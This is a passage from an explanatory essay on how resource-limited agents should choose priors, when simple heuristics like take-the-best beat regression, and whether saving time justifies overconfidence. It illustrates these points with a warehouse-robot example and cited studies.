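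Hülskamp and colleagues also separate three sources of error in a deployed network: too little data, imperfect copying of the exact posterior, and a prior that doesn't match the world. Better pretraining reduces only the second. More data may not correct for a bad prior either, since *SelectPFN* (2026) cites a proof that the effect of a trained-in prior doesn't have to fade as data accumulate.

### Ignorance priors

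If an agent has no relevant experience, it can give every possibility the same probability. The traditional justification is the principle of insufficient reason, which is that an agent should treat possibilities alike unless it has a reason to favour one. MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, applies this to facts that are fixed but require too much computation to work out. If an agent knows only that the 10^100th decimal digit of pi is odd, it seems natural to give each of the five odd digits a probability of 1/5.

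A prior of 1/2 takes almost no computation to build or use, and it limits the worst-case penalty. Suppose an agent's penalty is the square of the gap between its forecast and the truth, where the truth counts as 1 or 0. A forecast of 1/2 always has a penalty of 1/4, while any other forecast has a larger penalty in one of the two cases. MacFie notes that, under worst-case scoring, always answering 1/2 is optimal unless the agent can solve the problem exactly. But he considers this result trivial and prefers to score an agent on the mix of problems that come up in practice, which makes the base rate relevant again.

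Suppose the robot with the 70% sensor has time for only one report. With an even prior, it follows the report and is right 70% of the time in any warehouse, which is its worst-case guarantee. With a prior of 0.9 that the aisle is clear, it drives on even after a "blocked" report. It is right 90% of the time if nine aisles in ten are clear, but only 50% of the time if half of them are. An operator therefore has a good reason to choose the even prior when they know nothing about the warehouse, but usually not when they have a few hundred past cases.

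One difficulty with giving every possibility equal probability is that the prior depends on how the agent lists the possibilities. If the robot lists "clear" and "blocked", it starts with a 50% probability that the aisle is blocked. If it lists "clear", "blocked by a pallet", "blocked by a person" and "blocked by a spill", it starts at 75%.

The choice of prior can determine whether the agent learns at all. Suppose an agent sees a coin that may be bent land heads ten times in a row. If it began by treating every possible value of the coin's bias as equally likely, it now gives another head a probability of 11/12, by the rule of succession. If it instead began by treating every possible *sequence* of heads and tails as equally likely, it gives another head a probability of 1/2, and would still do so after ten thousand heads. This second prior rules out learning from experience, even though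 it sounds like the more modest assumption. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, mention it as a prior that doesn't predict well.

### Priors that favour short descriptions

In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior meant to work for any pattern a computer could produce. The hypotheses are computer programs, and each program gets a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits. The prior probability of a sequence x is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with x:

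M(x) = sum of 2^(−length of p), over all programs p whose output begins with x.

This is also the probability that a universal computer, one that can imitate any other computer, would print x at the start of its output if coin flips determined each bit of its program. A particular 10-bit program has probability 1/1,024 and a 15-bit program has probability 1/32,768, so the shorter program gets 32 times as much weight. To predict, the agent discards the programs whose output contradicts what it has seen and averages the predictions of the rest by weight.

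The guarantee is remarkably strong. Measure a predictor's loss at each step as minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, so that a forecast of 1/2 costs one bit. Let Q be any rival predictor that a program of L bits can compute. Since the sum includes Q with a weight of at least 2^(−L),

M(x) ≥ 2^(−L) × Q(x), and therefore loss of M ≤ loss of Q + L.

*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) derives the same bound, and Sterkenburg gives a version for any weighted mixture of predictors. Solomonoff's method loses at most 10 bits more than a rival predictor that takes 10 bits to describe, however long the sequence. The extra loss from initially favouring the wrong predictor therefore has a limit fixed in advance.

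No computer can calculate M. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) notes that computable functions can approximate it ever more closely, but an agent can't in general tell how close it has come. Sterkenburg explains a deeper obstacle, which is that no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern. The argument goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, one can build a sequence by running the predictor at each step and writing down whichever symbol the predictor rates less likely. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, yet the predictor never gives the next symbol more than a 50% chance, so it fails to learn the pattern.

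MacFie concludes that an incomputable prior cannot be the right trade-off between quality and efficiency. Which programs count as short also depends on the programming language, and a bad choice of language can produce a dogmatic prior.

### Priors that favour fast computation

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a computable alternative in 2002, which he called the speed prior. Filan and colleagues study a variant that divides each program's weight by its running time:

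weight of a program = 2^(−length) / (number of steps it takes).

Each doubling of the running time therefore counts against a program as much as one extra bit of length. Compare a 10-bit program that takes 4,096 steps with a 15-bit program that takes 16 steps to produce the same data. On length alone, the first is ahead by 32 to 1. But it takes 256 times as long, so the second wins overall by 256/32, or 8 to 1. (Schmidhuber's original prior in effect counts length twice, which would put the shorter program back ahead by roughly 4 to 1.)

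Favouring patterns that are quick to compute is convenient, but it also assumes something about the world. Under the variant, the sequences that no program can produce within t steps share a total prior probability of at most 1/t. An agent with this prior therefore starts out at least 99.9999% confident that the pattern it faces takes no more than a million steps to produce, and that confidence has no basis if the world doesn't favour fast processes.

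Filan and colleagues prove that the prior nevertheless predicts well when the source is reasonably easy to compute. The condition is that some program can estimate the source's probabilities, to within a constant factor, in polynomial time (a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the sequence's length). Let L be the expected loss of a predictor that already knows the source, with each prediction losing between 0 and 1. Then, over n predictions,

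extra loss ≤ 2D + 2√(L × D),

where D grows no faster than the logarithm of n. The constant depends on the source, but suppose for illustration that D is exactly the natural logarithm of n. Over a million predictions, D is then 13.8. If a perfectly informed predictor would make no mistakes, the speed prior makes at most 28. If the informed predictor would make 100,000, the speed prior makes at most about 2,400 more. The extra loss per prediction shrinks toward zero as the sequence gets longer.

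But the prior itself is not fast to compute. Filan and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time program can approximate it to any fixed relative accuracy on every sequence. The proof resembles Putnam's argument. If such a program existed, you could use it to build a sequence that always continues with the symbol the program considers less likely. That sequence would take only polynomial time to compute, so by the theorem above the predictor should make very few mistakes on it. But the sequence is built so that the predictor is wrong at every step, which is a contradiction.

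The best method they give for their own variant takes doubly exponential time. When n is 10, 2^(2^n) has 309 digits. Schmidhuber's version takes exponential time, or polynomial time on sequences that are easy to compute. However, its known guarantee covers only sequences without randomness.

A prior that favours fast hypotheses doesn't by itself make an agent fast. Each program's weight reflects its own running time, but the agent has to run a huge number of programs, check which ones match the data, and add up the weights of those that do. To get the exact total, it must include even slow programs with low weights.

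Conditioning on evidence is a large part of the difficulty. *Learning with Simulators* (Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) constructs a universal simulator that quickly produces artificial histories and gives some weight to every process a program can simulate within a set polynomial time. But if one-way functions exist, it is hard to draw a history from the simulator that agrees with what the agent has already seen. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography relies on them. The paper's learning method, which uses histories drawn without conditioning on evidence, works for every process the simulator covers, but its running time grows exponentially with the complexity of the rules it has to learn.

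There is probably no general shortcut for choosing a prior. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) shows that an agent could run a time-limited version of Solomonoff's method efficiently if it could efficiently estimate the length of the shortest program that produces a given string in limited time. But *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020) explains that this kind of universal prediction is infeasible if and only if one-way functions exist, and cryptographers generally assume that they do.

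| Prior | Cost to build | Cost to use | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned base rate | Past cases | One lookup | Accurate while the base rate stays the same |
| Amortised inference | Long training | One pass | None in general; usually close to exact for problems common in training |
| Ignorance prior | A list of possibilities | One lookup | Best worst case, for a given list |
| Short programs (Solomonoff) | A choice of programming language | No computer can do it | Total extra log loss at most the length of the rival's program |
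| Fast programs (speed prior) | A choice of programming language | More than polynomial time in the worst case | Extra loss per prediction shrinks to zero if the source is easy to estimate |

An agent with only seconds to decide can't compute either of the last two priors, though they are useful standards for judging simpler ones. In practice, it chooses between a learned prior and an ignorance prior, and that choice should depend on how closely the coming decisions resemble past ones.

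### Considering only hypotheses that run in time

An agent can also save time by limiting the hypotheses before weighing them. MacFie suggests fixing a budget of computation and choosing the best method that fits within it. Filan and colleagues describe an early result by the computer scientist Vladimir Vovk, who set limits on program length and running time in advance and obtained a predictor that runs in polynomial time. The predictor succeeds only on sources within those limits, so an agent whose limits are too tight may never learn the true pattern.

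Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, develop this approach for an agent that makes a long series of decisions. In each round, the agent picks an option and receives a reward between 0 and 1. A hypothesis is a program that recommends an option and promises a reward, and the agent considers only hypotheses that run within a time limit. It doesn't need to give each hypothesis a probability of being true. It has to meet two requirements:

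- **No overestimation:** in the long run, the rewards the agent expects must not exceed, on average, the rewards it gets.
- **Coverage:** if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent expects, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation. The agent may go on rejecting it only if the rewards in those tests fall further and further short of the promises.

Suppose that in each round the agent can take a sure payment of 0.6 or bet on a remote binary digit of pi, which pays 1 if the digit is 1 and nothing otherwise. The digits are different each time, and no program can predict them better than chance within the time limit. A hypothesis that recommends the sure payment and predicts a payoff of 0.6 is always correct, so the agent must come to expect at least 0.6. A hypothesis that recommends the bet and predicts 0.9 overestimates the payoff by 0.4 per test on average, so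 the agent can reject it. If the sure payment were 0.4, the agent would come to follow a hypothesis that recommends the bet and predicts an average payoff just under 0.5. The agent ends up acting as if each digit had a 50% chance of being 1 because of its record of results, without relying on a principle of insufficient reason.

An auction can put this into practice. Each hypothesis recommends an action and predicts its reward. It has an account and can bid up to the predicted reward or its balance, whichever is lower. The highest bidder pays its bid, the agent follows its recommendation, and the resulting reward goes into its account. Hypotheses that predict too much reward run out of money. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance each round. The allowance shrinks over time, but its total grows without limit, so even a bankrupt hypothesis eventually gets another test.

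Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such an agent needs only slightly more time than the hypotheses it considers, and that the same amount of time would not be enough. This result is far better than the one for speed priors. The agent only compares bids and keeps accounts, so it never has to total the weights of all possible programs.

However, the guarantees hold only in the limit of indefinitely many decisions, and getting close to that limit can take very long. As one option, Oesterheld and colleagues suggest giving the i-th hypothesis on the list an allowance of 1/(n × i²) in round n. Suppose the first hypothesis reliably earns 0.6, and the tenth would earn 0.9 if the agent followed it. If all accounts start empty, the tenth must save more than 0.6 from its allowance before it can win, which takes over 10^25 rounds. A larger allowance would shorten the wait, but some hypotheses would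 still have to come before others. The order of the list and the size of the allowances therefore act much like a prior, and somebody has to choose them before the first decision.

The method also requires that decisions repeat and that the agent can survive its mistakes. It aims for reward in the current round and ignores later consequences. The agent tests a hypothesis by acting on it, so a robot can test the unreliable hypothesis "the aisle is clear" only by driving into the aisle.

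## Why can a rule that ignores evidence be more accurate?

An agent with few past cases to learn from can easily mistake chance patterns in them for real ones. Some simple rules avoid this by ignoring most of the evidence, and they sometimes predict new cases better than statistical methods that use all of it. Psychologists call this a less-is-more effect. If the effect were general, an agent with little time could use the quick rule without losing accuracy.

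### Take-the-best and tallying

Suppose the warehouse robot must choose between a left and a right route. It knows which route is shorter, which is emptier and which is wider. Researchers call such facts cues. The robot also knows which route was faster in five past cases. The pattern below follows an example in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (Parpart, Jones and Love, 2018), with invented labels.

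| Case | Shorter | Emptier | Wider | Faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | Right | Tie | Right |
| 2 | Left | Right | Left | Right |
| 3 | Tie | Right | Tie | Left |
| 4 | Left | Left | Left | Left |
| 5 | Left | Left | Right | Left |

A cue's validity is the share of cases it gets right, leaving out ties. The shorter route was faster in three cases out of four, the emptier route in four out of five, and the wider route in only one out of three. The robot should therefore treat being narrower, not wider, as the sign of a faster route, which gives that cue a validity of two thirds.

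In a new case, the left route is shorter, but the right route is emptier and wider. Three methods handle it as follows:

- **Take-the-best** goes through the cues from the most valid to the least, stops at the first one that separates the options, and follows it. Emptiness comes first, so the robot goes right.
- **Tallying** gives each cue one vote. Left wins by two to one, because it is shorter and narrower.
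- **Linear regression** finds the weights that together best fit the past cases. Counting left as +1 and right as −1, the weights are 0.40 for shorter, 0.37 for emptier and −0.34 for wider. The total is 0.40 − 0.37 + 0.34 = 0.37, so the robot goes left.

Regression accounts for the overlap between cues, so it gives length slightly more weight than emptiness, even though emptiness has the higher validity. The two simple rules ignore this overlap.

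Suppose a chance delay had made the right route faster in case 3. The emptier route would then have been faster in every case, and the regression weights would become 0, 1 and 0. That one delay would change regression's choice from left to right, but take-the-best would still choose right and tallying would still choose left.

### How the rules do on new cases

Gigerenzer and Goldstein proposed take-the-best in 1996 for problems with several overlapping pieces of information, where calculations with Bayes' rule quickly become intractable. Three years later, they and Czerlinski tested the simple rules on 20 datasets, with questions such as which of two houses sold for more. Each method learned from half the data and predicted the other half, over 1,000 random splits. Katsikopoulos, Schooler and Hertwig (2010), in *The Robust Beauty of Ordinary Information*, give the average scores:

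| Method | Correct when cues are only "high" or "low" | Correct with the full numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | 68% | 76% |
| Tallying | 69% | not reported |
| Take-the-best | 71% | 76% |
| Naive Bayes | 73% | not reported |

In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) recall asking audiences to guess how accurate take-the-best would be. Experienced decision theorists expected it to score five to ten points below regression, and nobody guessed that it would win. It also looked up an average of 2.4 cues per decision, compared with 7.7 for regression and tallying.

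However, take-the-best beats regression only when every cue is reduced to "high" or "low". With the full numbers, the two methods tie. Naive Bayes also beat take-the-best on the simplified cues. It uses every cue, weighted by its validity, but treats the cues as independent. The contest therefore gives better support for ignoring the overlap between cues than for ignoring cues.

A larger comparison found no advantage for the simple rules when examples were plentiful. *Learning From Small Samples*, by Şimşek and Buckmann, used 63 datasets and again trained each method on half the objects. Logistic regression, which is regression for yes-or-no outcomes, scored 74.7%, take-the-best 74.3% and tallying 72.5%. With very few examples, tallying did best.

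### Bias and variance

Gigerenzer and Brighton explain less-is-more effects by splitting the average squared error of a prediction into three parts:

total error = bias² + variance + noise.

Training a method many times, each time on a different random sample, can produce different estimates. Bias is the gap between the truth and the average estimate. Variance measures how much the estimates differ between samples. Noise is the part of the outcome that no method can predict. A flexible method can fit many patterns, which keeps its bias low, but some of the patterns it fits are accidents of the sample.

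London's daily temperatures in 2000 illustrate how a simpler rule can be more accurate. Researchers fitted curves of increasing complexity to random samples of 30 days. More complex curves always fitted the sample better, but a fairly simple curve (a polynomial of degree 4) best predicted the other days.

A rigid assumption can be more accurate than an estimate when there are few examples. Suppose the true weight of a cue is 0.6, and a rigid rule always uses 0.5. Its squared error is 0.1², or 0.01, however many examples are available. A flexible method averages noisy measurements of the weight, each with a variance of 1, so its expected squared error after n examples is 1/n. The rigid rule therefore has the lower expected error when there are fewer than 100 examples.

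| Examples | Always use 0.5 | Average the examples | Best mixture of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.0100 | 0.0400 | 0.0080 |
| 100 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0050 |
| 400 | 0.0100 | 0.0025 | 0.0020 |

The rigid rule is more accurate until there are 100 examples. In general, a rigid rule loses this advantage when the number of examples reaches the variance of one measurement divided by the square of the gap between the assumption and the truth. The advantage therefore lasts longer if the data are noisy or the assumption is nearly right. If the true weight were 1.0, the gap would be 0.5 and four examples would be enough to match the rule's accuracy.

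The mixture in the last column is better than either pure method at every sample size. It gives the examples a weight of n/(n + 100), as the updating formula does for a prior worth 100 observations. Psychologists studied this kind of trade-off decades ago. *The Early Roots of Statistical Learning in the Psychometric Literature* (2019) describes an early analysis in which the best amount of shrinkage depended on the sample size and on how strongly the cue and the outcome were related. It also describes a dispute from the 1970s. Wainer argued that equal weights help in almost any circumstance, while Pruzek and Frederick argued that they help only in very limited ones.

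### How the balance turns as examples accumulate

Parpart and colleagues reanalysed one of the 20 datasets, which has ten cues about 22 houses. After training on 20 pairs of houses, take-the-best was better than regression at predicting which of two houses sold for more, but after 100 pairs, regression was better.

The simple rules do well at first because they require little learning. Tallying needs only each cue's direction, which is whether a high value counts for or against an option. Şimşek and Buckmann show how quickly an agent can learn this. If a cue points to the right option 80% of the time, an agent that infers its direction from a single informative example will decide correctly in 68% of new cases. With three examples the figure is 74%, and it can never exceed 80%.

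Katsikopoulos and colleagues trained nine methods on between two and ten objects. Tallying was the most accurate with two objects, and take-the-best using full numerical cue values was the most accurate with three to ten. With seven objects, take-the-best reached 74% accuracy, close to the 76% it reached when trained on half of each dataset. It usually ranked the top cues wrongly at these sample sizes, but this had little effect on its accuracy. In the smallest samples, its accuracy depended mostly on getting the direction of each cue right.

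An agent can also take the directions from general knowledge, but they may be wrong. The same researchers asked 50 students in Berlin to guess the directions of 51 cues in ten datasets. In seven of the datasets, take-the-best with the majority's guesses scored 68%, the same as when it learned from half the data. In the other three it scored 42%, worse than chance. In one of these three, stretches of highway with higher speed limits had *fewer* accidents. When a rule takes its directions from intuition, more accident data cannot correct such a mistake.

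### The simple rules as infinitely strong priors

Parpart and colleagues proved that both rules are limits of Bayesian learning, reached as a prior becomes infinitely strong. Their starting point is ridge regression, a standard method for keeping estimated weights small. It chooses the weights that minimise

(squared error on the examples) + θ × (sum of the squared weights).

The penalty θ has the same effect as a bell-shaped prior centred on zero for each weight. If the prior has standard deviation η and the outcomes have noise variance σ², then θ = σ²/η². A narrower prior is stronger and gives a larger penalty. At θ = 0, the method is ordinary regression.

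To get tallying, they assume that the agent knows each cue's direction. The prior for each weight is then half a bell curve, which rules out weights with the wrong sign. As η shrinks, all the weights shrink toward zero, but each one's average approaches the same value:

average weight → η × √(2/π), or about 0.8η, with the sign of the cue's direction.

Equal weights lead to the same choice whether they are tiny or large, so the learner just counts the cues that favor each option. The examples then have no influence; that is, the prior is dogmatic about the relative importance of the cues.

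Take-the-best needs a more artificial construction, which runs one regression per cue. In the regression for emptiness, a prior centred on zero pulls the weights on length and width towards zero but leaves the weight on emptiness free. If this prior has no strength, every regression matches ordinary regression. If it is infinitely strong, each regression uses only its own cue, with a weight of 2 × validity − 1. For the robot's five cases, the weights are 0.5 for shorter, 0.6 for emptier and −0.33 for wider. In the new case, the three regressions favour left by 0.5, right by 0.6 and left by 0.33. Choosing the side with the largest number gives take-the-best, and choosing the side favoured by more regressions gives tallying.

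The prior alone doesn't produce take-the-best, so the researchers also had to add a decision rule. They acknowledge that this second model is misspecified because it treats a single outcome as several. The result for tallying is more straightforward.

They then tested priors of about 20 different strengths on the same 20 datasets, with 10, 20 or 115 training pairs. When the model was given the cue directions, a prior of medium strength did best in every dataset at every sample size, and even the weakest prior beat tallying. When the second model had to learn the directions from 10 or 20 pairs, the less-is-more effect returned, with tallying beating ordinary regression in 11 datasets and take-the-best beating it in 18. The best prior was still usually of medium strength. Its strength varied between datasets but was roughly the same for all three sample sizes within each dataset.

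### Is ignoring evidence an advantage in itself?

Gigerenzer and Brighton argue that ignoring evidence can make a rule more accurate. They write that a less-is-more effect means minds "would not gain anything from relying on complex strategies", even if gathering information and computing took no time or effort. Parpart and colleagues reply that the effect appears only because the method being compared with the simple rule uses the data badly. Ordinary regression in effect has no prior, so it gives a small sample too much weight. A learner with a suitable prior would give the sample less weight without discarding any of it.

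Parpart and colleagues are right about the mathematics. Good showed that free evidence cannot hurt, in expectation, an agent with a correct model and prior, and in their simulations there was usually a better method than either simple rule. But they found the best prior strength by scoring every prior on the test cases, whereas an agent with ten examples has to choose one before it sees the answers. If the agent in the calculation above thinks its prior is worth 10 examples when the best value is 100, its squared error after 25 examples is 0.021, twice that of the rigid rule.

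Bobadilla-Suarez, Jones and Love (2020), in *Robust priors for regularized regression*, found a way to make choosing the strength of a prior less risky. They shrank the regression weights toward those that tallying or take-the-best would use, instead of toward zero. Ordinary ridge regression became less accurate when the penalty was too large, but the new versions stayed accurate at every strength across the 20 datasets. An agent that makes the prior much too strong ends up with the simple rule. The prior still has to be sensible, because shrinking toward shuffled regression weights did not work. The method also uses the same examples both to set the prior and to update it, which the researchers warn could make it overconfident.

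*Free Energy Heuristics* (Bogdan, 2026) proves that, under some conditions, an agent that is uncertain how reliable its evidence is should stop after a limited number of cues and ignore the rest. Under stronger conditions, its choices match those of take-the-best. But the agent minimises a quantity that includes an explicit penalty for committing to a view of its own reliability, so the theorem doesn't show that discarding free evidence makes an agent more accurate.

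Bogdan also tested seven language models on questions such as one-off forecasts and open dilemmas. Longer reasoning lowered their accuracy by about 17 percentage points, but caused no such drop on control questions with definite answers. The effect was clear in the capable mid-sized and larger models, weaker in the two frontier systems, and absent or reversed in the two weakest. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, found a similar effect when models predicted grades. With longer reasoning, some models shifted from relying on reasonable priors to relying on plausible but irrelevant features, and a few worked examples largely corrected this. These results show that more computation can make a real system less accurate, but not that more evidence can. The extra reasoning added no new facts, while the worked examples added some and improved the predictions.

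Simple rules can also be the right choice for an agent that already knows something about its cues. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) describes a network, trained to make good decisions with limited resources, that relied on one cue when it had the ranking of the cues, weighted them equally when it had only their directions, and used unequal weights when it had neither. Everyday problems may often suit such rules. In *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025), Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues had a language model generate about 10,000 realistic classification problems, and in most of them only a few features mattered much.

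The findings therefore favour a moderately strong prior over ignoring evidence, if the agent can set the prior's strength sensibly and has time to use it. Otherwise, a simple rule remains a good choice.

### How to test this on a machine

We can directly measure how much time a machine saves by ignoring evidence. *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) suggests how. Its simulated agent is penalized for departing from a simple default policy, and the researchers lower that penalty to reduce the relative disadvantage of weighing several cues. A similar test could compare take-the-best with a learner that uses every cue and a prior whose strength the designers fixed on other tasks. If take-the-best is still more accurate when the machine isn't penalized for taking time, ignoring evidence has an advantage beyond saving time. If it does better only when time is penalized, its advantage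 comes from the time saved.

On the simplified cues in the 20 datasets, naive Bayes was right two percentage points more often than take-the-best, but it needed about 5.3 more cues per decision. If a wrong choice delays the robot by 50 seconds, the extra accuracy saves one second per decision on average. Using all the cues is then worthwhile if each extra cue takes less than about 0.19 seconds to obtain.

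How much time a simple rule saves depends mostly on how long the machine takes to get its cues. A computer that already has them can multiply eight numbers by eight weights in almost no time, so tallying saves very little over a weighted sum. Take-the-best can save a lot of time if each cue requires a sensor reading or a database query. Critics have objected that ranking the cues for take-the-best requires a lot of work beforehand, and Katsikopoulos and colleagues cite a count of 30,627 comparisons for a problem with 83 German cities and nine cues. That would be a lot of work for a person, but a computer can do it easily and before any decision is urgent.

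The learner that uses all the evidence should also be allowed to stop early. If four cues have weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, the first one that separates the options outweighs all the rest combined, so a weighted rule can stop where take-the-best does and give the same answer. With the robot's regression weights of 0.40, 0.37 and 0.34, the weighted rule can stop after two cues if they agree, but it needs the third if they don't.

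## Can the time saved justify overconfidence?

An agent can act at once while believing that it is only 70% likely to be right. When time is short, it needs less confidence before it acts, but the need for speed isn't by itself a reason to be more confident than its evidence supports.

The two approaches give different results. Take the earlier example of the robot with the 70% sensor and a false prior of 0.9 that the aisle is clear, in a warehouse where half the aisles are blocked. To save time, it could instead have kept the even prior and lowered the threshold:

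| Robot | Average number of reports | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| False prior of 0.9, acts at 95% | 5.7 | 21% |
| Even prior, acts at a net three reports (92.7%) | 6.4 | 7.3% |
| Even prior, acts at a net two reports (84.5%) | 3.4 | 15.5% |

Stopping at a net two reports is both quicker and more accurate than using the false prior, and it takes no more calculation.

False certainty can also distort other decisions that use the same belief. Suppose the robot is 70% sure that the aisle is clear and has to move immediately. At full speed, the trip takes 10 seconds if the aisle is clear and 100 if it is blocked. At half speed, it takes 20 or 40. The average is 37 seconds at full speed and 26 at half speed, so the robot should go slowly. If it were wrongly 99% sure, it would expect full speed to take about 11 seconds and would choose full speed. It would set off no sooner, so the overconfidence would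 save no thinking time and add 11 seconds to the average trip.

The robot can also save computation by planning only for a clear aisle while leaving its estimate at 70%. Anyone who defends overconfidence therefore has to name a benefit that a false belief provides and a lower threshold or a simpler plan doesn't. Economists and biologists have looked for such a benefit in the effort of handling evidence, the speed of learning and contests with rivals.

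### When reading evidence takes effort

In the model mentioned earlier, an agent stops reading signals because each one takes a little effort, and its behaviour looks like overconfidence. Halpern and colleagues have in mind the effort of reading a newspaper article or watching a film attentively. To an observer, the agent seems to give early evidence more weight than late evidence, a habit called first-impression bias.

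In the same model, two agents can polarise, meaning they reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Suppose two robots have the 70% sensor, and a mistake is as harmful as the delay from 50 reports, so each should stop when one kind of report outnumbers the other by three. Robot A has already had one "clear" report and robot B one "blocked" report. Both then receive the same six reports, two "clear" followed by four "blocked".

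After the two "clear" reports, Robot A has a net count of three in favor of "clear" and stops, 92.7% confident that the aisle is clear. Robot B's net count is only one, so it keeps reading. After the last report, B is 92.7% confident that the aisle is blocked. If A had read all six reports, it would have been 70% confident that the aisle was blocked.

Neither robot is overconfident. Over many aisles, robots that stop at a net three are right 92.7% of the time, which matches their confidence. Robot A stopped early, and its early evidence happened to mislead it. We could distinguish this from overconfidence by giving A the four "blocked" reports without making it collect them. An agent that had stopped to save effort would then change its mind. If A still claimed 92.7% confidence, it would be overconfident, and saving effort would no longer explain why.

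Besides stopping early, people seem to miss or misread some of the evidence they get. In an experiment by Aydogan, Baillon and colleagues (2025), subjects misread 19% of the signals that contradicted their priors and acted as if they had missed 28% of all signals. If the robot misses reports at random, it has less evidence but stays calibrated, because it reads the remaining reports correctly. Misreading reports that contradict its beliefs makes it overconfident. Suppose the robot gets one "clear" report and from then on mistakes 19% of "blocked" reports for "clear" ones. After counting two more "clear" reports, it believes it is 92.7% likely to be right, when the true figure is 87.7%. The misreading saves no time, because the robot has already spent the time needed to get the report.

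An agent that stops early benefits from the effort it saves, but others may be worse off if they ask for its opinion and assume that it read everything.

### When memory is small

An agent may also be unable to store what it has read. Wilson (2014), in *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing*, studied an agent that sees a long sequence of signals and then has to choose between two actions. After each signal, the sequence has a small, fixed chance of ending. The agent has only a few memory states, and its current state is its only record of the signals it has seen.

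Halpern and colleagues describe the best design. The states form a line from "almost certainly good" at one end to "almost certainly bad" at the other. The agent ignores every signal except the strongest one for each side, and each of those moves it, with some probability, one step toward that side. At either end, the agent is very unlikely to move back when a contrary signal arrives.

We can see why by giving the warehouse robot such a memory. A "clear" report moves it one step toward one end and a "blocked" report one step toward the other. When it has to decide, it goes with the nearer end, or picks at random if it is in the middle. After a very long run of reports, it is right this often:

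| How often a contrary report moves the robot off an end | Three states | Five states |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 75% | 88% |
| One time in ten | 83% | 95% |
| One time in a hundred | 84% | 97% |

Stubbornness helps because the robot can't record any more "clear" reports once it reaches the end of the line, so a single "blocked" report would offset too much of the earlier evidence. By ignoring most "blocked" reports, the robot in effect waits for a run of them. This is still second best to having more memory, since Wilson proves that, under a stated condition, an agent's best achievable payoff rises strictly with each additional memory state.

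This design also produces polarisation. Halpern and colleagues imagine two five-state agents that start one step apart. Early signals favour "good", and the agent that started closer to that end gets stuck there. The other stops one step short, so when the signals turn, it moves all the way to "bad". Wilson also lists confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, among the habits that the best design reproduces.

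A stubborn agent of this kind can be well calibrated too. After a long run, the odds that the five-state robot is at the correct end are about 30 to 1, however rarely it leaves its end states. If it reports 97% confidence whenever it is at either end, it is right 97% of the time. It would be overconfident only if it treated being at an end as certainty.

The argument for stubborn end states also fits an agent with a lot of evidence and little memory better than one in a hurry. A robot in the wrong end state that responds to one contrary report in ten needs about 14 reports on average to take its first step away, and one that responds to one in a hundred needs about 143. An agent in a hurry has so little evidence that it could usually store all of it.

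Stubbornness is no longer the best design if the truth can change. Halpern and colleagues also studied an agent that repeatedly chooses between a safe action, which earns nothing, and a risky one, which earns a point in good times and loses one in bad times. In each round, times switch between good and bad with a probability of 0.001. The agent gets signals only when it takes the risky action, so it has to try it occasionally even when times seem bad. An agent that always knew the truth would earn an average of 0.5 points per round. A simple agent with five states and no sticky ends earned more than 0.4, and one with two states earned more than 0.15.

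### Can overconfidence speed up learning?

Some biases cancel out over many observations, while others build up. In *Welfare Comparisons for Biased Learning*, Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2024) rank one bias as more harmful than another if it gives a lower expected payoff, under the true probabilities, in every decision the agent might face. They compare biases both for an agent that sees a single signal and for one that sees many.

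In their main example, the agent raises the multiplier in Bayes' rule to a power:

posterior odds = prior odds × (P(E given H) / P(E given not-H))^*c*.

The power *c* is 1 for a correct learner. If *c* is 2, the agent counts every report as two independent reports, which makes it overconfident. The power can also differ between good and bad news.

If two biased learners both find the truth eventually, the one that gets there faster makes fewer mistakes along the way. The efficiency index measures this speed. For the robot's sensor, it works as follows:

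1. Find the share of "clear" reports, q, that would leave the robot undecided.
2. Take the share of "clear" reports that the sensor actually produces, p. This is 0.7 in a clear aisle and 0.3 in a blocked one.
3. For each kind of aisle, calculate how unusual the undecided mix would be: q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).
4. The index is the smaller of the two results.

After T reports, the chance of a wrong choice is roughly proportional to e^(−index × T). A higher index therefore means the robot is less likely to meet a run of reports that confuses it.

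| How the robot counts reports | Undecided when the share of "clear" is | Index | Reports needed to match 100 for a correct learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 50% | 0.087 | 100 |
| Every report as ten | 50% | 0.087 | 100 |
| "Clear" as 1.05, "blocked" as 1 | 48.8% | 0.077 | 113 |
| "Clear" as 1.5, "blocked" as 1 | 40% | 0.023 | about 390 |

In this sense, a large bias can do better than a tiny one. Counting every report as ten makes the robot far too confident, but it exaggerates the evidence equally on both sides, so the balance still favors the right answer. A 5% preference for good news, though small, pushes the robot in the same direction with every report. If "clear" reports counted for more than 7/3 times as much as "blocked" ones, the robot would eventually become certain that every aisle was clear.

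The imbalance can be large in people. Frick and colleagues cite an experiment by Mobius and three co-authors on how people learn about their own ability, which estimated a power of 0.27 for good news and 0.17 for bad. The participants underreacted to both, which matters little in the long run. But if the robot's reports had the same imbalance, the robot would need about five times as many as a correct learner.

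The result supports overconfidence less than it may seem to. Frick and colleagues prove that no such bias can beat the correct learner's index, and that only biases with the same power on both sides can match it. Even among those, a smaller exaggeration is never worse than a larger one, for any decision and any number of signals. Another kind of overconfidence, overrating one's chance of success whatever the truth is, always slows learning, and the stronger it is, the more it does so.

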